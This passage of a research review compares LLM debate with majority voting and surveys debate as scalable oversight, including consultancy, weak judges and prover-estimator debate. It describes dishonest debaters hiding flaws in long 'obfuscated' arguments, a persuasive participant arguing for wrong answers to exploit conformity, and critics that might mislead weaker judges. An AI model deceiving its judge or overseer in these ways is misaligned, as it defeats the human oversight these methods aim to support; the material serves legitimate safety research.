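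Debate beat voting only when all three votes differed. With Llama, debate corrected 25% to 28% of the vote's wrong answers however much the votes agreed, so the difference came from how many right answers it changed to wrong ones. When all three votes differed, only about 12 of the 74 results were right, so debate had few right answers to lose. When all three agreed, about 66 were right, and debate made 18 of them wrong.

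A simple rule is therefore to vote first and debate only if all three answers differ. This scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single method for each model, but neither gain was statistically significant. The rule also skips debate on most of the questions where debate helps. With Llama, 31 of the 47 fixes occurred when at least two votes agreed.

A perfect selector, which always used whichever method was right, would have gained about 14 points on MuSiQue. This overstates what a real selector could achieve, because the methods sampled their answers separately and some of the gain comes from having three chances to be right by luck.

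### A panel of GPT-5.5 instances

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three instances of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether given evidence supports a claim, one as a sceptic, one as an advocate and one as an expert in the subject. Each answered alone, then read the others' arguments and answered again. Fixed rules then combined their verdicts, starting with a majority vote.

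Across six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above to 4.4 points below that of a single answer from GPT-5 mini. It was reliably better on two and reliably worse on one. The panel used a different model, so these differences don't measure the effect of debate. On the benchmark with the largest gain, the panel scored 85.3%, but a reasoning model used as an alternative baseline scored 90.9% alone.

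In the panel's transcripts, the second round of arguments mostly repeated the first. Ji measured how far the second-round arguments differed in meaning from everything in the first round, on a scale where 0 means no difference, and the median was 0.07. The advocate and the expert also tended to be wrong on the same claims (their errors had correlations of 0.67 to 0.93), so their two votes out of three provide little more information than one.

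The panel's gains came largely from a change in how readily it accepted claims. On the benchmark where it gained 8.5 points, it recognised 76.4% of supported claims, up from 58.4%, and was slightly worse at rejecting unsupported ones. On another benchmark, it accepted fewer claims of both kinds. Chen and colleagues' collaborative debate had a similar effect on error detection. All three GPT-5.5 instances read the same evidence, so discussion could point out an overlooked detail but couldn't add facts missing from that evidence.

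Ji then rewrote the roles to see whether better instructions would help. The best version raised accuracy on 120 test claims from 53.3% to 59.2%, mostly by telling the sceptic not to reject valid paraphrases and to give a verdict when support was missing. This gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of versions tested. The original panel and all seven alternatives failed on the same 49 claims.

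### Why the studies disagree

The type of question explains part of the disagreement. In arithmetic, wrong answers are spread across many numbers, so the right answer can win a vote even if only a few instances give it. Choi and colleagues' Qwen instances were right about 81% of the time individually and 99% when they voted. Adding votes doesn't help when many instances choose the same tempting wrong option, but a good argument might change their answers.

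Debate seems to do better against voting on harder question sets. Zhu and colleagues repeated Choi and colleagues' comparison with five instances and five rounds, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on eight sets. Voting scored higher in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Debate scored higher with both models only on formal logic and GPQA, the two hardest sets. But debate made five times as many calls as voting, so even these results don't show that it beats voting with the same number of calls.

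The choice of model also matters, but size alone doesn't determine whether debate wins. Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate beat voting with a 70B model, but when Choi and colleagues had three GPT-4 instances debate for one round, they scored within one point of voting on all four sets tested. Debate also looks worse in studies that use many rounds. Choi and colleagues' Qwen group fell from 73.8% with two rounds to 70.5% with five, and Wunderlich and colleagues got their best results with only two rounds.

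The studies also measure cost differently. A model can process a long prompt much faster than it can write the same number of tokens, so a comparison based on computing time is more favourable to debate than one that counts every token. On MuSiQue, Hu and colleagues' debates with Llama cost 2.4 times as much as a vote of three at the provider's prices, mostly because the model had to reread the passages on every call.

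Many differences are within the margin of error. A score of 80% on 300 questions is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, and Choi and colleagues had only 126 questions on formal logic. Wunderlich and colleagues' scores are uncertain by about 3 points, more than the 2.7-point lead of mixture-of-agents over voting, and they report the best of several set-ups for each method, which favours methods with more settings to vary. Testing all methods on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than these margins suggest. But if debate and voting gave different results on 15% of questions, it would still take about 3,400 questions to establish a lead of 1.3 points.

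## Why debating models abandon correct answers, and what reduces it

Debate often does worse than voting because instances that start with the right answer give it up. To find out why they do, Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten instances of one small model debate for three rounds, each reading the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In one control, self-correction, each instance got the same request to reconsider but saw only its own previous answer. In the other, each instance read reasoning from unrelated problems. All three versions ended with a vote among the ten instances.

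GSM-Hard consists of school math problems with the numbers replaced by larger, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard contains questions on college physics, college mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Questions and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
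| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Debate never beat self-correction here, although it used 2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The significance tests treat three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions, so the smaller gaps for the other models are less certain than they look. With Qwen, debate's six-point deficit on MMLU-Hard disappeared at a higher sampling temperature, where debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%.

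Much of debate's improvement over a single answer probably came from letting the model write more, because the first prompt limited the explanation to four lines. A single Qwen instance that was allowed a longer explanation and told to verify its work scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard using 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401 tokens.

### Conformity

The next table shows how the instances behaved in the last round, as percentages. Agreement is the share of instances that gave the group's most common answer.

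| Questions and model | Matched peers' most common answer | Agreement, debate | Agreement, self-correction | Break rate, debate | Fix rate, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 73.4 | 83.5 | 73.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 26.5 | 42.3 | 55.2 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 58.4 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 85.5 | 90.1 | 81.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 80.5 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
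| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 70.2 | 79.6 | 64.0 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

The first column, which reaches 85.5%, seems to include instances that held the majority's answer from the start, although Bertalanič and Fortuna describe it as the rate at which instances abandon their own reasoning for that answer. On MMLU-Hard, 87.2% of Qwen's instances already gave the group's most common answer before reading anything from the others.

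A better measure of conformity is how much more the instances agree after debate than after self-correction. The difference is 16 to 21 points for Llama and 8 to 11 for Qwen. Ministral's instances didn't agree more on either set. So two of the three models do conform, but much less than the 85.5% suggests. A persuasive participant that deliberately argues for wrong answers can exploit this conformity and lower the group's accuracy.

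Conformity also doesn't explain all of debate's losses. When each Qwen instance read only two peers on MMLU-Hard, agreement was 81.6%, about the same as after self-correction, but accuracy was still only 60.7%.

In a smaller test on GSM-Hard, the larger Qwen2.5-32B conformed more. Agreement was 96.5% after debate and 79.3% after self-correction, but accuracy was lower after debate (58.6%) than after self-correction (63.0%). No group changed its answer in the last round.

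### Fragile reasoning

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard has a different cause. Its instances abandoned 70% of their correct answers in the last round, but they agreed with each other less than after self-correction, so they weren't simply copying the majority. Reading unrelated reasoning also lowered accuracy, though not as much. Reading nine other solutions of any kind seems to have disrupted the model's own work.

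In 100 of Ministral's 300 attempts, self-correction produced the right answer and debate did not. In 56 of those, most of the debating instances had been right in the first round, so a majority vote at that point would have given the right answer. The opposite happened in only 17 attempts.

For Qwen on both sets and Ministral on MMLU-Hard, the fix rate was higher than the break rate, but debate still did worse than self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the vote must have cancelled out the improvement in individual answers. On MMLU-Hard, there may have been no improvement to cancel out. About 60% of Qwen's individual answers there were right, so a break rate of 12.9% lowers accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (0.129 × 60) and a fix rate of 18.9% raises it by 7.6 (0.189 × 40).

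### Correct answers that the vote discards

After Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard, at least one instance had the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. This gap of 32.3 points was the largest in any of the debates. A gap alone isn't evidence against debate, because it was larger after self-correction in the other five combinations of model and question set. With Llama on MMLU-Hard, it was 41.7 points after self-correction and 24.3 after debate. When ten instances choose separately among four options, some will pick the right one by luck, which widens the gap.

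Debate left fewer right answers to choose from than self-correction did. At least one Llama instance was right on 69.3% of MMLU-Hard questions after debate, compared with 89.3% after self-correction. The additional right answers from self-correction are useful only if the system has a better way than voting to select them.

One option is to have another model check the minority answers. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes a code review tool that does this at its more expensive settings. An additional reviewer receives the findings and can look for evidence in other files before deciding what to report. At the cheapest setting, the tool reports an issue only if enough reviewers flag it, so a bug that only one reviewer found can go unreported.

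### Disagreement in words only

Reasoning models change their answers much less often. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the debate with Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, instances changed 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers per round. Between the first vote and the end of the debate, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 72.0% on GSM-Hard and rose from 86.0% to 90.0% on MMLU-Hard, where self-correction reached 87.0%. Each set had only 100 questions, so these differences amount to at most four questions. Between 94% and 97% of instances matched their peers' most common answer, but since so few changed their answers, most must have agreed from the start.

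Qian found similar stability in newer models, using 50 survey questions about political and social issues. These questions have no right answer, so the experiment measures whether debate changes a model's position, not whether the change is an improvement. Two or three models first answered alone and then replied to each other. For each reply, a program told the model to seek common ground (friendly) or to test the other's position hard (hostile), or gave neither instruction. The model also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which option it now chose.

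The table shows the results for debates between two models, in per cent.

| Models | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, hostile | Changed option in a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.3 | 16.7 | 4.1 |
| Two different GPT-5.6 models | 81.0 | 19.3 | 5.2 |
| Models from different developers | 70.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 |

Tone greatly changed how much agreement the models reported, and a separate judge model found much the same pattern in their replies. But the models kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases over whole debates, including those among three models.

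Part of the explanation is that models can argue about reasons while agreeing on the answer. One question asked whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl, and GPT-5.6 Terra and a model called Inkling both completely disagreed with that view. Given a hostile instruction, Terra attacked two of Inkling's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation, but had no reason to change its answer.

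Qian also secretly told one model to oppose the other's conclusion. The share of replies in which the other model leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%. That other model changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction. The forced arguments did make one model, Qwen3.8-27B, less supportive of its earlier reasoning. It rated its own earlier statement 5.5 out of 7, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler text.

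Models rarely accepted an objection, but when they did, they usually changed their answers. In 55 turns, a model strongly agreed with a peer that had just leaned towards disagreement. Copies of Terra and pairs of GPT-5.6 models always changed their chosen option in these turns, and models from different developers did so 55% of the time.

These results are compatible with the conformity seen in Llama and the older Qwen models, because Qian's models were newer and each faced one or two peers instead of nine. They changed their answers about as often as Qwen3-8B did in the earlier experiment, which suggests that the type of model matters more than the lack of a right answer. No experiment has varied the type of model and the presence of a right answer separately. An instruction to disagree can make a transcript look like careful scrutiny without affecting the result.

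### Shared errors

Even instances that never influence each other can make the same mistake. Suppose a model gets 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. In the first column below, its instances err independently. In the second, 10% of the questions mislead every instance, and each instance independently gets one in nine of the rest wrong, so its total error rate is still 20%.

| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
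|---|---|---|
| Vote of three is wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Vote of nine is wrong | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| Critic misses the helper's error | 20% | 56% |

Going from three voters to nine removes most of the mistakes if errors are independent, but if errors are shared, no number of voters can bring the error rate below 10%. The last row assumes that a critic notices an error only if it would have answered the question correctly itself. Shared errors reduce the benefit of a critic even more than that of a small vote, because the critic often gets the same questions wrong as the helper.

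Using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so finding an independent critic may become harder as models improve.

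In the largest test of a mixed panel, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (*Second Opinions or Echoes?*, 2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences. Each model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's as well as another human's did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. They also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised. A second group of people would miss some of these too, so this figure doesn't show how much worse the models are.

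Discussion did not correct the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Nine models then acted as the official who accepts or rejects a paper. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them. The decisions may also have been wrong.

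Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, prompts about missed weaknesses and instructions not to conform. None made the models' judgements independent while also improving their scores. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) also found that AI reviewers agreed too much, both on the same paper and across different papers.

Models can make the same errors because of a shared habit as well as missing knowledge. The Russian magazine Эксперт, in *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, reports on a study in which ten models judged 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The three strongest models agreed on 90, but 28 of those shared verdicts contradicted medical experts. In 26 of the 28, the models called a claim disputed when the experts considered it true or false. For example, the experts rejected the claim that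 a rosehip drink raises blood sugar, but the models called it disputed because someone might add sugar or honey. A critic with the same habit would probably approve of that verdict.

A second model can still help if it works independently. Help Net Security reports that in GitHub's tests on 219 proposed code changes, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up at the same cost.

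Bertalanič and Fortuna got mostly poor results with mixed groups, but the comparison is unreliable. A group of five Qwen and five Llama instances started with at least one right answer on only 19.3% of GSM-Hard problems, although a single Qwen instance had been right on 25.6%. The mixed groups probably faced harder problems or had a fault in their set-up.

### More varied starting answers

Zhu and colleagues increased variety without adding another model. Their program draws ten answers from one model and starts the debate with the five that cover the most distinct answers. If eight answers are A, one is B and one is C, the debate starts with three As, one B and one C. This makes the right answer more likely to be included, but it hides how common A was.

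The share of questions on which at least one of the five starting answers was right rose from 79.2% to 91.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% with Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's increase is surprisingly large, because its average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. To account for the increase, about three quarters of the additional answers would have to be right, even though few draws produced them.

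The effect on final answers was much smaller. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions, calculated from the published scores. The last three rows involve additional training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied start, trained to combine answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |
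| Trained to use confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained to use confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Starting with varied answers improved debate by 4.6 and 2.8 points, but debate then beat the vote by only 0.6 and 1.0 points. On the full MMLU set, these debates scored more than two points below the vote with both models. The vote also used only five answers, while the debates drew ten before discussion began.

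### Calibrated confidence

Giving confident peers more weight helps only if they are more likely to be right, but in untrained models confidence is only weakly related to correctness. In the first round of Bertalanič and Fortuna's GSM-Hard debates, between 78% and 96% of confidence ratings were the maximum of 100. Debate made the ratings even less informative. After self-correction on MMLU-Hard, Qwen instances with right answers were on average 4.2 points more confident than those with wrong answers, but after debate the gap was only 1.4 points.

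Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to give more accurate ratings. An instance states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which the program converts to a probability *w*. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward is

log(*w*) if the answer is right, and log(1 − *w*) if it is wrong.

If an instance has a 60% chance of being right but states 90% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 × log(0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.1) = −0.98. If it states 60%, its expected reward is −0.67, the highest it can get. On average, overstating confidence therefore loses more reward on wrong answers than it gains on right ones. The training also rewards right answers during the debate, so that instances learn when to trust a confident peer.

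With this training, debate without a varied start beat the vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. The comparison favours debate, because the voting models had no additional training. Comparing the two trained versions with a varied start isolates the effect of confidence better, and there the confidence reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The training also seems to transfer to new questions. On GPQA, which the training did not include, confidence-trained debate scored 35.0% with Qwen and 35.2% with Llama, compared with 33.5% and 29.0% for the vote.

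### Choosing whom to read and when to debate

Reading fewer peers uses fewer tokens, but the choice of peers seems to matter more than their number. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment on GSM-Hard, Qwen scored 59.7% with 8,251 tokens when each instance read two random peers, and 58.8% with 18,240 tokens when each read all nine. Feng and colleagues' PEAR, which chooses two critics for each instance, beat random selection by almost six points.

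A system could also debate only the questions on which discussion is likely to help, but disagreement among the first answers is a weak predictor of which questions those are. Across 26,624 cases, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the variety of Qwen's first answers and the gain from debate, and 0.02 for Llama, so variety explains less than 1% of the variation in the gain. This helps explain why Hu and colleagues gained less than two points by debating only when all three votes differed. Variety is more useful for choosing which types of task to debate, because harder question sets produced more varied answers and larger gains.

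Qian suggests giving the debaters different information or tools. In one of the debates, a model changed its answer after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question, which the first model had not considered. Models with the same prompt and similar knowledge can rarely give each other new information. Qian did not test the suggestion, but it fits Kim and colleagues' results on financial questions, where debaters with search tools did much better than a single agent.

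## Debate before a judge

Judged debate, unlike peer debate, depends on whether an argument between two stronger parties can lead a weaker judge to the truth.

### The 2018 proposal

The debate that Irving and colleagues proposed has four rules:

1. Both debaters see a question and state an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
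4. One side's gain is the other's loss.

The verdict serves as a training reward. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

In this design, each debater chooses to argue for the answer it thinks will win. Irving and colleagues hope that this will be the truth, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while the opponent only needs to expose one flaw. Most later experiments instead assign the sides, so one debater must argue for a wrong answer.

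### How a dispute narrows

The judge doesn't need to hear every relevant argument, because the debaters can keep narrowing the debate to the part they disagree about. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, and Bob says there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each step, Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

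| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | Bob's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 contains only 2 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 contains only 1 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 contains none |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 is not prime |

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has added a few numbers and tested one of them. With about a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

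Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished solution can handle problems in the class NP, such as the 3-SAT puzzles described earlier. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most researchers believe is much larger. PSPACE includes finding the best move in many board games.

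Disputes in ordinary language can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

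Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest player didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. Committing to an answer early makes lying harder because the liar can't change the answer to fit what has already been revealed.

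### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range was wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often keep the opponent from locating the error. They had people debate physics questions before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but neither could find the error in. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

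The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can pick a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help.

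An honest debater who can't locate the error in a long argument can only say that there must be one somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The judge can rarely tell who is right by checking a few steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is extremely hard. But they saw no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. The honest ones were also long, and an error in any of their many steps could have overturned them.

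### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debaters repeat these steps on that smaller claim until they reach one the judge can check directly. The prover earns reward in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it was right about the direction.

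Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true while still rejecting the claim as a whole. The prover will probably pick a true part, where the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low, and earn little. If it hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

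The estimator needs only somewhat more computation than the prover if each claim splits into a few parts. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts.

An honest prover needs an argument that can survive small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ *ρ* × *ε*,

where *ε* is the largest chance that any one part is wrong. In their example, two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority was lost, so *ρ* is 4. For a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, *ρ* is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to sink the whole proof.

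The prover loses, even when it is right, if every argument it can find is too unstable. This is the safer kind of mistake, but the stability requirement rules out many correct arguments, including long proofs in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a formal proof checker. Their guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about some. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which they have since corrected.

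The theory assumes that training finds the strategies that the rules reward. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models this way. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or gave uninformative arguments. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method, but the model used for the debaters had only one billion parameters and may have been too weak.

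### Consultancy and the early experiments

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, the usual baseline for judged debate, in 2023. In consultancy, one model argues unopposed and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' study to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat when the researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant then scores 50%, however capable the consultant is. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it thinks is right, so the same judge would be as accurate as the model. Open consultancy is the more realistic baseline because it is closer to a user asking a model a question.

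The main experiments of 2024 found that debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science fiction stories that the judge couldn't read, though a program verified the debaters' quotations. Human judges scored 60% without help, 78% with assigned consultancy and 88% with debate, while model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%. Model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, most without a hidden text. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine, but without a hidden text it gave the judge little or no advantage over answering alone. In open consultancy,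 where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, judges found it about equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong one. When a debater chose its own side and faced an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers than in open consultancy, and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests newer models on tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees with the solution. Both then argue their case over two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

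The tasks were 976 programming contest problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising right solutions and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are right.

The table shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

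| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

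The three large gains were statistically significant. The other two results can't rule out a gain of a few points.

In the three pairings that benefited, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. If the verdict serves as a reward, approving a wrong solution teaches a model to repeat the mistake. When shown only the solution, Opus 4.5 also rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opinion made it accept correct solutions 33.3 points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

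Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as those who read the full debate, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time in the three pairings that benefited. A single critique would therefore have been just as useful and taken less computation, at least for judging existing answers.

The gain doesn't seem to come from extra computation alone. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants, each defending its own solution. Macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, possibly by chance, with the larger Qwen models and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones.

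### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. Both conditions held in the three pairings that benefited and failed in the other two. The critic was slightly worse than the judge for gpt-oss and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. With five pairings, the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough on its own.

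Another test supports the condition about the critic's advantage. Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the 122B model that the debaters used. They also tried a simpler prompt that dropped several instructions, including one to treat the proposer's defence as biased. The table shows macro-F1 for the same code problems.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
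|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | +7.3 |
| 122B, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | +3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | +1.9 |

The score with debate hardly changed, while the score without a critic rose by up to 12.8 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge worse at assessing an answer alone. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains on the puzzles may also be too high. The gain of 1.9 points with the stronger judge and simpler prompt wasn't statistically significant.

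In the pairings that benefited, the judge's accuracy with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own, so the judge was mostly relying on the critic's better judgement. That is valuable if the critic is honest. But these critics weren't rewarded for deceiving the judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weak judge could resist a stronger critic that was trying to mislead it.

Errors in a benchmark can also distort the results, because a critic can truthfully predict that a sound program will fail a faulty test. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the programs labelled wrong after debate, against 30% when they saw only the program. A later review flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and tests that rejected valid programs.

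### People and models as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might simply believe whatever fits their existing views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

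Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements they were assigned. Among people who read a debate, the share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance, but they became more confident in their answers.

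The result is encouraging but modest. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and 57.6% of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by 8.9 points, which could be due to chance in groups of this size. The strongest evidence for debate is that significantly more people switched to the right answer than away from it.

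Carro and colleagues also asked some participants about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. The participants' answers were right 58.4% of the time, similar to the 57.6% for the debated statement. This suggests that people had learned something about the topic, but neither result was significantly better than guessing.

Models also judged the debates. The table shows the percentage of correct answers they gave when the researchers did not assign them a starting belief, and it repeats the human figures for comparison.

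| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse after consultancy than after debate, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. People had more room to improve than the larger models, which remained far more accurate even when debate lowered their scores.

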